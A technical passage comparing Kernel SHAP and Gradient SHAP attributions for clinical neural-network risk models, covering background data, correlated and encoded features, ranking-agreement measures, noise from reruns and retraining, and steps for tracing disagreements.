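The background also determines what a patient is compared with. Chen and colleagues give the example of explaining an older man's mortality risk relative to other older men rather than to everyone. If every background patient is on a ventilator, a ventilated patient's attribution for ventilator use is exactly zero under both methods, however strongly the network relies on that feature. Whether the background rows come from the training set or the test set should matter much less. *RelShap* (2026),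 which proposes a variant of Shapley explanations, treats that choice as negligible if the two sets have similar distributions.

Rare outcomes make small random backgrounds unpredictable. In Kao and colleagues' heart-surgery data, about 1% of admissions ended in death, so a random sample of 100 has about a one in three chance of containing no deaths.

One response is to use a balanced background, in which half the patients died. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) tested this on the same intensive-care database in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*. Yuan was a co-author, and Deep SHAP was again the main estimator. They trained an MLP on 21 continuous variables and compared backgrounds of equal size in which 8.8% or 50% of patients had died. They explained predictions for either 8,982 patients with the original death rate or a balanced subset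 of 1,579.

They first looked for patients whose attributions ran against the general trend for a variable, such as an old patient whose age appeared to lower the risk, and marked 14 such points in the plots. Balancing the background made 11 of them follow the trend, and balancing the explained patients corrected two more. The most and least important variables stayed roughly the same. They then trained new networks on only the top 3, 4 and so on up to 20 variables from each ranking. Networks built from the fully balanced ranking generally predicted death better.

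Neither test shows that the balanced attributions describe the original network more accurately. A point that goes against the trend may be a real interaction, and a retrained network's accuracy measures how well the variables predict death, not how much the original network used them. When Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with Gradient SHAP, imbalance had a smaller effect than with Deep SHAP. They did not test Kernel SHAP.

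Balancing the background changes the attributions, even for a linear model. Suppose lactate averages 2 mmol/L in survivors and 6 in patients who died. With 8.8% deaths, the background average is about 2.35, well below the value for a patient with a lactate of 4. With 50% deaths, the average is 4, and that patient's lactate attribution falls to zero under both methods. An analyst can defend either background, but giving each method a different one would create a disagreement over lactate that is unrelated to their use of gradients or coalitions.

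As a compromise, Seldon's wrapper for Kernel SHAP can keep the original rows and weight them. GradientExplainer doesn't accept weights, so the analyst has to repeat rows in proportion to those weights.

### Summarising the background with k-means

K-means clustering groups the background patients and replaces each group with its average row. The SHAP documentation suggests it for large datasets, and Chen and colleagues recommend clustering-based selection for small backgrounds because it covers the data better than a few random rows. Seldon's wrapper warns users who pass more than 300 rows and has an automatic option that reduces the background to 300. For purely numerical data, this option uses k-means and weights each average row by the size of its group.

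A model's output for an average patient generally differs from its average output across patients, and the difference can change a ranking. In the log-odds example, reducing the background to a single cluster would replace its two rows with their mean, (6, 0.5).

| Probability explained | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original two rows, both methods | −0.009 | 0.125 | $x_2$ |
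| Mean row, Kernel SHAP | −0.046 | 0.030 | $x_1$ |
| Mean row, Gradient SHAP | −0.026 | 0.010 | $x_1$ |

The average predicted probability is 86.6% over the original rows and 99.8% for the mean row. The patient's prediction, 98.2%, lies between them. If Kernel SHAP used the mean row for speed while Gradient SHAP used the original rows, their rankings would be opposite, even though the methods agree on the order whenever they share a background. On log-odds, the attributions are −4 and 1.5 with either background because this model's log-odds are linear, which is generally not true of an MLP.

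Averaging also produces odd values for categorical features. Chen and colleagues note that the mean of a gender variable describes someone half female and half male. The SHAP library's `kmeans` function avoids fractions by rounding each value to the nearest one in the data, but it rounds each column separately. If 40% of a cluster were emergency admissions, 30% urgent and 30% elective, all three columns would round to zero, leaving the summary row with no admission type.

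### Correlated measurements

When measurements are correlated, Kernel SHAP's hybrid rows and Gradient SHAP's interpolated rows can both be unlikely, but not always equally so.

Arterial oxygen pressure and oxygen saturation illustrate the difference, because saturation rises with pressure along an S-shaped curve. On the standard curve, a pressure of 27 mmHg corresponds to a saturation of about 50%, and 100 mmHg to about 98%. Suppose the patient has the first pair of values and the background row has the second.

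| Row given to the network | Oxygen pressure | Saturation in the row | Saturation expected at that pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, pressure from the patient | 27 | 98% | 50% |
| Kernel SHAP, saturation from the patient | 100 | 50% | 98% |
| Gradient SHAP, halfway | 63.5 | 74% | 92% |

Gradient SHAP's row is closer to the curve here. If the relation were a straight line, all of Gradient SHAP's blended rows would be realistic. When the relation curves more sharply, or when patients fall into separate groups with nobody in between, the blended rows can be as improbable as the hybrid ones.

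Training leaves the network's output in such places largely undetermined, because it adjusts the weights only to reduce errors on the training rows. Take two features that never differ by more than 0.2 in any training patient, and a network with the output

$$f=0.6x_1+0.4x_2-w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-0.2).$$

The ReLU unit is off for every training patient. Its output and derivative are both zero, so the training error provides no gradient to correct $w$. Unless a general penalty on large weights changes it, $w$ keeps the value it had when the unit turned off.

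With a baseline of (0, 0) and a patient at (1, 1), Gradient SHAP evaluates gradients only on the line where the two features are equal, and attributes 0.6 to $x_1$ and 0.4 to $x_2$. Kernel SHAP also evaluates the network at (1, 0), where the unit is on, and attributes $0.6-0.4w$ to $x_1$ and $0.4+0.4w$ to $x_2$. It ranks $x_2$ above $x_1$ when $w$ exceeds 0.25, so its ranking depends on the value of $w$, which no patient's data determined.

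Gradient SHAP has a similar problem, even when every point on its line is realistic. If two features are exactly equal in all patients, adding $c(x_1-x_2)$ to the network changes no real patient's prediction, but it changes the gradient and shifts the two features' attributions by $+c\,(x_1-b_1)$ and $-c\,(x_2-b_2)$. Kernel SHAP's attributions shift by the same amounts, so the two methods can agree on a ranking that the data do not support.

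Sarpong and Commey report that earlier researchers exploited such unconstrained outputs by training models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on the artificial rows that Kernel SHAP uses, so that the discrimination did not show in the explanations.

### What conditional Shapley values change

Conditional Shapley values, the alternative definition from the first section, avoid impossible combinations by using the expected output given the known values:

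$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\right].$$

If a coalition contains an oxygen pressure of 27 mmHg, the saturation now comes from patients with similar pressures. This changes only the coalition values, not the regression or its weights.

The difficulty is estimating the conditional distributions, of which there are as many as there are coalitions. Aas and colleagues proposed four ways of doing it. The simplest treats the features as jointly normal, so that the expected values of the absent features are

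$$\mu_{\bar S\mid S}=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\left(x_S-\mu_S\right),$$

with the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ estimated from the training data. A second uses a Gaussian copula, which keeps each feature's own distribution and borrows only the dependence between features from the normal model. A third weights the training patients by how closely they match the known values. Matching works poorly when there are many known values, so the fourth method uses it for coalitions of up to three features and a parametric model for larger ones.

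They tested these methods on simulated data for which they could compute the correct conditional Shapley values. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, ordinary Kernel SHAP did worse than every alternative once the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a harder test with ten skewed, heavy-tailed features, its mean absolute error was 1.182, compared with 0.199 for the best combined method.

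They also explained a mortgage-default model with 28 features drawn from bank accounts. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk the most according to the combined method lowered it the most according to ordinary Kernel SHAP.

The results show that the two definitions of Shapley values can give opposite explanations on real, correlated data. They do not show that ordinary Kernel SHAP miscalculates the values it is meant to estimate, because the errors measure distance from conditional Shapley values. The models were also linear regressions and boosted trees, not neural networks, and the correct values for the mortgage customer are unknown.

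A drawback of conditional values is that they can give credit to features the model ignores, as in the first section's diabetes example. Suppose $f=x_1$, and both features are standardised normal variables with a correlation of 0.9. For a patient at (1, 1.5), the expected value of $x_1$ given only $x_2$ is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. The coalition values are 0 with neither feature known, 1 with only $x_1$, 1.35 with only $x_2$, and 1 with both. These give attributions of 0.325 for $x_1$ and 0.675 for $x_2$, so the unused feature ranks first. Ordinary Kernel SHAP and Gradient SHAP both give 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

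Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that did not include body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and systolic blood pressure, which the model did use. Chen and colleagues consider conditional values suited to finding what information a model depends on, and ordinary Shapley values suited to describing the function it computes.

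An analyst can compute conditional values with *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, but comparing them with standard Gradient SHAP changes more than the algorithm, because standard Gradient SHAP has no conditional setting. According to Captum's documentation, its version approximates SHAP values by assuming that the features are independent and the explanation is linear. When features are independent, conditional and ordinary Shapley values are equal, but Gradient SHAP can still differ from them because the network may contain interactions that Gradient SHAP divides differently.

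Combining correlated features is a simpler precaution, and it works with both methods. Aas and colleagues cluster features by rank correlation and add up the attributions within each cluster. In the example with the silent unit, the attributions were 0.6 and 0.4 under Gradient SHAP and, with $w=1$, 0.2 and 0.8 under Kernel SHAP, so the total is 1 under both methods. In a larger network the cluster totals can still differ, but the ranking no longer depends on how each method divides credit between two near-duplicates. The clusters should be the same for every patient and both methods.

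### Categories and missing values

An MLP needs numeric inputs, so analysts usually one-hot encode a category such as admission type, giving each type its own column of zeros and ones. When a measurement is missing, they often fill in (impute) a typical value and add a flag column that equals 1 if the value was missing. Both steps create strict relations between columns, and Gradient SHAP and Kernel SHAP both use inputs that break those relations.

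Suppose the patient was an emergency admission with a measured lactate of 6.0. The background patient was an elective admission whose lactate wasn't measured, so the software filled in the median, 2.0.

| | Emergency, urgent, elective | Lactate and missing flag |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | (1, 0, 0) | 6.0, flag 0 |
| Background row | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0, flag 1 |
| Kernel SHAP, first column from the patient | (1, 0, 1): two admission types | 6.0, flag 1: a high value marked missing |
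| Kernel SHAP, last column from the patient | (0, 0, 0): no admission type | 2.0, flag 0: an imputed value marked measured |
| Gradient SHAP, halfway | (0.5, 0, 0.5): half of each type | 4.0, flag 0.5: half missing |

Only the row with lactate 2.0 and flag 0 could describe a real patient. In training, every row with flag 1 had a lactate of exactly 2.0, so the network could not learn how risk varies with lactate when the flag was 1. Its output for Kernel SHAP's row with lactate 6.0 and flag 1 therefore depends on how its weights happen to extrapolate.

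Readers of a clinical ranking want one entry for admission type, even when it is encoded as three columns. The analyst can either compute an attribution for each column and sum the attributions, or treat the columns as a single feature, so that they are always included in or excluded from a coalition together.

Under Gradient SHAP the two ways give the same answer. All the columns in a group $G$ already move together along the line from the background row to the patient, and

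$$\sum_{i\in G}(x_i-b_i)\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

is the rate at which the output changes because of the whole group's movement. Averaging this rate along the line gives the group's attribution, whether one adds up the columns before averaging or after.

Kernel SHAP generally gives a group of columns a different total when they are merged into one feature, because merging changes the set of coalitions. For example, suppose $f=x_1x_2x_3$, every feature goes from 0 to 1, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ form a group. With separate columns, each feature gets 1/3, so the group's sum is 2/3. With the group merged into a single feature, the group and $x_3$ get 1/2 each. Gradient SHAP gives the group 2/3 either way.

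Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the features involved. If an interaction involves $g$ columns from the group and $o$ features outside it, summing the columns' attributions gives the group a share of $g/(g+o)$, while treating the group as one feature gives it $1/(1+o)$. These shares are equal only when $g=1$ or $o=0$, so the group's two totals can differ only if the network contains interactions between at least two of its columns and a feature outside it. A yes-or-no variable stored in one column never causes this difference, which is a reason to store sex and ventilator use in one column rather than two.

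The Alibi notebook compared the two approaches on census data, where one-hot encoding turned 12 variables into 49 columns. Summed and grouped Kernel SHAP ranked all 12 variables identically. However, the model was a logistic regression, whose log-odds contain no interactions, so the result is weak evidence that the rankings would also match for an MLP.

For a comparison with Gradient SHAP, grouping the columns in Kernel SHAP is usually better, because it never creates a patient with two admission types or none. But grouping can also make the methods disagree when they would agree on separate columns, as in the product example. Running Kernel SHAP both ways can show whether the treatment of categories explains a disagreement. It does if the ranking from summed column attributions matches Gradient SHAP's and the grouped ranking does not.

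Summing columns requires switching off Kernel SHAP's ten-feature default first, since it would otherwise discard most of the 49 columns. The attributions also have to be summed before taking the absolute value. If two columns of the same variable have attributions of 0.4 and −0.3 for a patient, the variable's attribution is 0.1, but adding absolute values would give 0.7.

Kernel SHAP can also explain the original records if the function it calls does the encoding and imputation. Each clinical variable is then one feature, so lactate and its missing flag always change together. Gradient SHAP needs derivatives, so it has to start from the encoded columns, and its output can split one variable across several columns. Summing Gradient SHAP's attributions over each variable's columns, including its missing flag, gives both methods the same features to compare.

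That match no longer holds if the imputation uses other measurements, for instance by predicting a missing lactate from bicarbonate. When Kernel SHAP works on the original records, changing bicarbonate also changes the imputed lactate, so Kernel SHAP attributes both effects to bicarbonate. Gradient SHAP works on data that has already been imputed, so it attributes lactate's effect to lactate. For a fair comparison, the analyst should impute once, save the completed data and give the same columns to both methods.

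Feature encoding can also affect the ranking. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025) showed that ordinary choices, such as grouping ages into bands or how to encode race, can change a feature's importance. They warn that someone could use this to hide discrimination. Two hospitals that encode age differently may therefore publish different rankings even if both use Kernel SHAP.

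Imputation can lower a variable's rank under both methods. Suppose 60% of patients have no lactate measurement and are assigned the median. A patient with an imputed lactate has the same value and flag as 60% of the background rows, and those rows contribute nothing to lactate's attribution. Averaged over all patients, lactate may rank low because most patients weren't tested, even if the network relies on it heavily when a result is available.

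## Measuring agreement and tracing its cause

Once both methods explain the same output against the same background rows, the analyst needs a way to measure how closely their rankings match. The same two rankings can score very differently on different measures. The attributions below, invented as an example, are in log-odds for one patient, and both sets sum to 1.70.

| Feature | Kernel SHAP | Rank | Gradient SHAP | Rank |
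|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 1.00 | 1 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Pulmonary pressure | 0.60 | 2 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Age | 0.31 | 3 | 0.28 | 4 |
| Bicarbonate | −0.29 | 4 | 0.32 | 3 |
| Sodium | 0.08 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 |

The methods rank lactate and pressure in opposite orders, and the gap between the two features is wide under both methods. They also reverse age and bicarbonate, but those two are nearly tied. Bicarbonate lowers the risk according to Kernel SHAP and raises it according to Gradient SHAP.

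### Correlation over the whole list

Spearman's correlation uses the difference $\delta_i$ between the two ranks of each feature. For $d$ features without ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

Four features here move by one place, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Kendall's correlation counts pairs of features. If the methods order $C$ pairs the same way and $D$ pairs in opposite ways, then

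$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{d(d-1)/2}.$$

Eight of the ten pairs match and two do not, so $\tau = 0.6$. The share of matching pairs, 0.8, is easier to explain to a clinician. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) calls this share pairwise rank agreement.

Neither coefficient accounts for the size of the gaps between attributions, so the trivial swap of age and bicarbonate lowers both by the same amount as the swap of lactate and pressure. They also don't reflect bicarbonate's change of sign, because the ranks come from absolute attributions. Ranking the signed values instead would lower Spearman's correlation to 0.6, but it would also place the features that lower the risk most at the bottom of the list.

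In a long list, the unimportant features largely determine the rank correlation. With 40 features, two rankings can have their top five in opposite orders and still have a Spearman correlation of 0.996 if they rank the rest identically. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, found a similar effect in real data. They trained six models, three of them MLPs, to predict from 47 features whether a shipment of medical supplies travelled by air. The models' Kernel SHAP rankings had Spearman correlations between 0.83 and 0.98. But the Jaccard index of their top five features (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) averaged only 0.44, and one pair of models shared only one top-five feature. The correlations were high because most of the 47 features had little importance in every model.

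### The top of the list

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about what they count as a disagreement, and built several measures around the top $k$ features. Let $T_k$ be the features that both methods place in their top $k$. Then

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|T_k|}{k},\qquad \text{rank agreement}=\frac{|\{i\in T_k:\text{same rank}\}|}{k},\qquad \text{sign agreement}=\frac{|\{i\in T_k:\text{same sign}\}|}{k}.$$

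| Measure | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ | $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sign agreement | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.8 |

An analyst could report perfect overlap or none from the same attributions by varying $k$, so the analyst should choose $k$ before seeing them. Two random rankings of $d$ features share $k/d$ of their top $k$ on average. For the top three of five features, this chance level is 0.6, and the observed 0.67 is only slightly above it. Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features in one test, where random rankings would average 0.71 and no two rankings could score below 0.6.

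Rank agreement is the strictest of these measures. If one method moves the fifth feature to first place and leaves the others in order, every feature in the top five changes position and the score is zero. Sign agreement ignores order, but it can drop because of a feature whose attribution is so close to zero that its sign means little.

Rank-biased overlap avoids a single cut-off by averaging the overlap at every depth, with more weight near the top. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for lists such as search results, which may have only some items in common. If $A_k$ is the overlap at depth $k$,

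$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}p^{\,k-1}A_k .$$

The persistence $p$, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the weights fall with depth. When both methods rank the same $d$ features, $A_k$ is 1 from depth $d$ onwards. The example loses all of the weight at depth 1 and a third of the weight at depth 3, so with $p=0.8$ the score is $1-0.2-0.2\times0.64/3=0.76$. The same rankings score 0.46 with $p=0.5$ and 0.87 with $p=0.9$, so a score can't be interpreted without knowing $p$.

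The score also cannot reach zero when both lists contain the same features. With $p=0.8$, two lists that rank five features in opposite order still score 0.53, which a reader could mistake for moderate agreement.

For a clinical ranking, top-$k$ overlap and sign agreement are the most useful pair of measures, with pairwise agreement added to compare the order of the features. The attributions should appear alongside any agreement score, since no single number can replace them.

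### Ties and near-ties

Exact ties come mainly from Kernel SHAP's default feature selection. Suppose a model has 40 features, both methods rank the same ten features highest, in the same order, and Kernel SHAP gives the other 30 attributions of zero. If all 30 receive their average rank, 25.5, Spearman's correlation with Gradient SHAP's full ranking is 0.76. If the software breaks the ties at random, the correlation averages 0.58, which hides the perfect agreement on the top ten.

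When both rankings contain ties, as in two runs of Kernel SHAP, breaking them by column order creates false agreement. The tied features end up in the same order in both lists. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, show that this inflates rank-biased overlap, while random tie-breaking adds noise. For Kendall's correlation there are two standard corrections. Take five features, with lactate and pressure in opposite orders and the other three at zero in both rankings:

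| Treatment of ties | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|
| Broken by column order | 0.80 |
| $\tau_a$, the average over all ways of breaking them | 0.50 |
| $\tau_b$, which adjusts for the tied pairs | 0.71 |

Corsi and Urbano explain that $\tau_a$ suits comparing a ranking with a reference, and $\tau_b$ suits comparing two rankings when neither is the reference. Comparisons of Kernel SHAP and Gradient SHAP normally have no reference ranking, so $\tau_b$ is the better fit.

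Near-ties are more common than exact ones, and no correction removes them automatically. Suppose the gap between two features' absolute attributions is $\Delta$, and reruns change that gap with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the errors are roughly normal, one run puts the pair in the wrong order with probability

$$P(\text{wrong order})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, checked this formula for retrained models on 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets. For pairs with a ratio $\Delta/\sigma$ between 0.5 and 1, it predicted reversals 22.7% of the time and they observed 22.9%. Below 0.5 it was too pessimistic, predicting 40% against an observed 18%. All 228 pairs with a ratio above 1.96 reversed less than 5% of the time.

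In the five-feature example, Kernel SHAP ranks age ahead of bicarbonate by 0.02. If $\sigma$ is 0.03, a single run gets that order wrong about 25% of the time, and two runs give different orders about 38% of the time. Gradient SHAP's opposite order is therefore no evidence that the methods differ. The methods also rank lactate and pressure in opposite orders, but the gap between those features is 0.40 under Kernel SHAP and 0.25 under Gradient SHAP. Both gaps are many times the noise, so that reversal needs an explanation, as does bicarbonate's change of sign. The methods agree on the order of eight of the nine pairs other than age and bicarbonate.

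### Identical global rankings, opposite local ones

The three-feature ReLU network that produced a complete reversal earlier also shows how averaging over patients can hide one. Its first patient was (1, 3, 1), with a baseline of zeros. Add a second patient at (3, 1, 1):

| | Kernel SHAP | Ranking | Gradient SHAP | Ranking | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (1, 3, 1) | 0.5, 0.8, 0.55 | 2, 3, 1 | 1.0, 0.3, 0.55 | 1, 3, 2 | −1 |
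| Patient (3, 1, 1) | 0.5, 0.6, 0.55 | 2, 3, 1 | 0, 1.1, 0.55 | 2, 3, 1 | 1 |
| Mean absolute attribution | 0.5, 0.7, 0.55 | 2, 3, 1 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.55 | 2, 3, 1 | 1 |

The two methods give identical global attributions but rank the first patient's features in opposite orders. Gradient SHAP credits the minimum of features 1 and 2 entirely to feature 1 in the first patient and entirely to feature 2 in the second. Kernel SHAP splits that credit equally between the two features, so the methods' averages over the two patients match.

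The averages match exactly because there are equal numbers of each kind of patient, but the rankings would match even if the numbers were somewhat unequal. If a share $q$ of patients are like the first and the rest are like the second, Kernel SHAP's global attributions are 0.5, $0.6+0.2q$ and 0.55, while Gradient SHAP's are $q$, $1.1-0.8q$ and 0.55. The two global rankings stay the same until $q$ reaches 55%. The two methods could therefore rank the features in opposite orders for more than half of the patients, and the published global ranking would not show it.

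The two methods can also agree on the order of features for every patient but disagree on the global order. Suppose Kernel SHAP gives two features 0.6 and 0.4 for one patient and 0.3 and 0.7 for another, while Gradient SHAP gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then 0.4 and 0.6. Averaged over both patients, Kernel SHAP ranks the second feature higher (0.55 against 0.45) and Gradient SHAP ranks the first higher (0.65 against 0.35).

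An analyst should therefore calculate agreement for each patient as well as for the group, and report the distribution of the patient-level values, not just their average. In the two-patient table, the mean local correlation is 0, but it would also be 0 if the rankings were unrelated for every patient.

### How much one method disagrees with itself

A low agreement score between Kernel SHAP and Gradient SHAP means little until we know how well each method agrees with its own reruns. For one feature, let the two methods' long-run averages be $\mu_K$ and $\mu_G$ and their standard deviations between runs $\sigma_K$ and $\sigma_G$. If the runs are independent, the expected squared difference between one run of each is

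$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat\phi_K-\hat\phi_G)^2\right]=(\mu_K-\mu_G)^2+\sigma_K^2+\sigma_G^2 .$$

Even if the methods have identical averages, the last two terms remain. Two runs of Kernel SHAP differ by $2\sigma_K^2$ on the same scale, so $2\sigma_K^2$ is the natural reference value for the difference between the methods.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this noise on four tabular datasets with five kinds of model, including MLPs. They kept the trained model and the person whose prediction was being explained fixed, ran Kernel SHAP five times with different random samples of 100 background rows, and compared all ten pairs of runs. In separate runs, they retrained the model and kept the explanation settings fixed. They did not test Gradient SHAP.

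The highest rates they highlight came from the FT-Transformer, a neural network that applies attention (the mechanism behind language models) to the columns of a table. The set of top three features differed between runs in the following shares of comparisons:

| Dataset | Features | Top-three set differed |
|---|---|---|
| ACS Income (census records) | 8 | 24% |
| German Credit | 16 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 30% |
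| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 49% |

On Give Me Some Credit, even the leading feature differed in 42.9% of run pairs. For 67.7% of the 9,000 borrowers, the five runs did not all rank the same feature first. On German Credit and Diabetes, the leading feature differed in only 4.4% and 5.9% of run pairs, so the Give Me Some Credit result is an extreme case for Kernel SHAP.

In that extreme case, Hwang and colleagues' budget of 1,024 covered every coalition of the ten features, so the instability came from the choice of 100 background rows. Increasing the background to 1,600 rows reduced the share of run pairs with different top-three sets from 49% to 19%. Giving both methods the same rows keeps this instability from being mistaken for a disagreement between them, although both rankings might still change with a new sample.

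Two results are closer to a clinical MLP. On the Diabetes data, which record measurements such as glucose and body mass index for 392 women, an MLP's leading feature differed in 9.0% of run pairs and its top-three set in about 20%. On heart-arrhythmia records with 278 features, an MLP's leading feature differed in 37.9% of run pairs. The arrhythmia runs used Kernel SHAP's ten-feature selection, and the Jaccard index of the selected sets averaged 0.34, or about five shared features out of ten. Both the background rows and the sampled coalitions changed between runs, so the study cannot separate their effects.

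The attribution values had usually changed very little. When Hwang and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between explanations, almost none of the comparisons exceeded the level they expected from a random model. Many attributions were close together, so small changes reordered them. Rankings could change even when the model was confident. The FT-Transformer gave one loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, yet the set of top three features differed in all ten pairs of runs. The applicant's number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh.

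Averaging the background into k-means clusters made the runs much more consistent, but their results consistently differed from the explanation based on the whole training set. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the set of top three features differed from that full-background reference in 89% of comparisons with k-means, against 6% with random samples of the same size. Hwang and colleagues note that a compressed background defines different Shapley values, so the difference is not necessarily an estimation error. But when comparing methods, stable reruns of Kernel SHAP with k-means are no evidence that its ranking applies to the original patients.

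### Retraining the network

A different kind of instability comes from the network. Two MLPs trained on the same kind of data can be about equally accurate but rely on different features, especially when several features carry the same information.

Caraker and colleagues measured both kinds of noise on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which has 569 tumour samples and 30 features. They trained 20 MLPs, ranked the features globally with Kernel SHAP, and called a pair of features unstable if its order reversed more than 10% of the time. As a control, they ran Kernel SHAP 20 times on one MLP with different background samples.

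| What changed | Unstable pairs, out of 435 | Average reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| The trained MLP | 380 (87%) | 28% |
| 50 background rows, same MLP | 47 (11%) | 3% |
| 200 background rows, same MLP | 18 (4%) | 2% |

Two nearly interchangeable features, worst perimeter and worst area, swapped places in the ranking 40% of the time across the retrained networks, but never when only the background changed.

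The 87% overstates the effect of a new random initialisation alone. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that each seed also changed the split between training and test data, so the networks learned from different patients and the rankings covered different patients. When they held both sets fixed for XGBoost, a tree-based method, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%. They did not report the same check for MLPs. The threshold for counting a pair as unstable is also low, since a pair that reverses 11% of the time counts the same as one that reverses half the time.

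Other results vary widely. In Balfaqih and Arief's freight data, the baseline MLP's top-five sets had an average Jaccard index of 0.38 across retraining runs, or between two and three features in common. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports an average Spearman correlation of 0.909 between an MLP's rankings with different seeds. Rankings look far more stable by this measure, which covers the whole list and may hide changes at the top. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) describes an ensemble built on the Framingham heart data. Diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two most important predictors in one model but ranked at the bottom in some of the others.

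Dataset size may explain part of the variation. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed the rankings more than rerunning did on the two datasets with fewer than 1,000 people, and less on the two with about 45,000. Many clinical datasets are small, so it is worth checking them for retraining noise.

The comparison has to use the same saved network for both methods, because retraining it for the second method would mix variation from retraining with disagreement between the methods. With the network fixed, retraining cannot explain why the two rankings differ. But if retraining reorders the features far more than switching between Kernel SHAP and Gradient SHAP does, the choice of method is not the main source of uncertainty in the published ranking.

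### Tracing a disagreement

The checks below run from the least to the most demanding. The analyst should measure agreement again after each change, on the same patients with the same measures.

1. **Check completeness.** For each patient, compare each method's sum with the prediction minus the average background prediction. If the two sums differ by about the same amount for every patient, the methods probably use different background data, because the average background prediction is the only part of the total that patients share. A difference that changes systematically with the patient's risk suggests different outputs, such as log-odds and probability. If only Gradient SHAP misses its total, it may need more draws. If more draws don't help, the likely causes are smoothing, a hard threshold or a fault in the gradients.

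2. **Rerun each method.** Keep the network, patients and background fixed and change only the random seed. Five runs of each method give ten pairs of runs within each method and 25 between them. If the methods agree with each other about as well as they agree with themselves, noise is a sufficient explanation. If only one method varies, only that one needs a larger budget. When Kernel SHAP samples coalitions, exactly identical reruns usually mean that the software drew the same coalitions again. Hwang and colleagues found that its seed setting had no effect in that situation, so the analyst should check that the attributions really change.

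3. **Match the output and the background.** The previous section described the usual mismatches. Correct them one at a time. If the rankings then agree, the mismatch caused the disagreement, and the original comparison was not evidence about the methods.

4. **Remove feature selection.** Set `l1_reg=0` in Kernel SHAP. If the whole-list correlation rises but the top-three overlap stays the same, the selection was distorting only the lower part of the ranking, and the disagreement at the top has another cause.

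5. **Raise the budgets.** Use four times as many coalitions and gradient draws, which should roughly halve the random error. If the differences between the methods shrink at that rate, they were mostly noise. If they settle at a value well above the remaining noise, more sampling will not remove them.

6. **Compute an exact reference where possible.** Evaluating every coalition gives the Shapley values without any sampling error. If Kernel SHAP differs from them, its budget or settings are still at fault. If it matches them and Gradient SHAP still differs, Gradient SHAP needs an accurate reference of its own before the analyst can blame the method.

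Kernel SHAP's attributions always sum to the required total, so the first check cannot detect sampling error, but it can reveal that two runs explained different outputs. Adding an explanation's attributions to its average background prediction should give the model's output. When Hwang and colleagues did this, the results of the sampled and full-background runs for one FT-Transformer differed by up to 0.216 in probability. They therefore warn against blaming the background alone for the differences between those neural-network explanations.

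Computing the exact reference for one patient takes about 3.3 million network evaluations with 15 features and 100 background rows. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 people with 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows. At that speed, the exact reference takes about five minutes per patient, which is practical for a few dozen patients but not for thousands. SHAP's documentation recommends its ExactExplainer for fewer than about 15 features, counting only those whose values differ from the background for that patient.

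Computing a reference for Gradient SHAP takes much less computation. With all 100 background rows and 200 evenly spaced points on each line, it takes 20,000 gradient evaluations. For a model with too many features to enumerate every coalition, the analyst can run Kernel SHAP twice with a very large number of sampled coalitions and check that the two results agree before using either as a reference.

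A logistic regression provides a separate test of the code. On the log-odds scale, both methods should give feature $i$ its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the background average. Balfaqih and Arief tested their own Kernel SHAP code this way and found errors below 0.000005. If either method's error exceeds its sampling noise, the code or the settings are wrong, because a linear model has no interactions to divide among the features.

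If the two references for the MLP still disagree after these checks, the remaining difference comes from how the methods split interactions between features. The analyst can test whether a pair of features is responsible by switching each one between its background and patient values. In the three-feature network, with feature 3 at its baseline value, the first patient's outputs are 1.30 with features 1 and 2 both present, 0 with only feature 1, 0.30 with only feature 2, and 0 with neither. The interaction is $1.30-0-0.30+0=1.0$. Kernel SHAP assigns half of it to each feature, while Gradient SHAP assigns all of it to feature 1. Moving 0.5 from feature 2 to feature 1 turns Kernel SHAP's attributions of 0.5 and 0.8 into Gradient SHAP's 1.0 and 0.3, which accounts for the entire reversal in their ranking.

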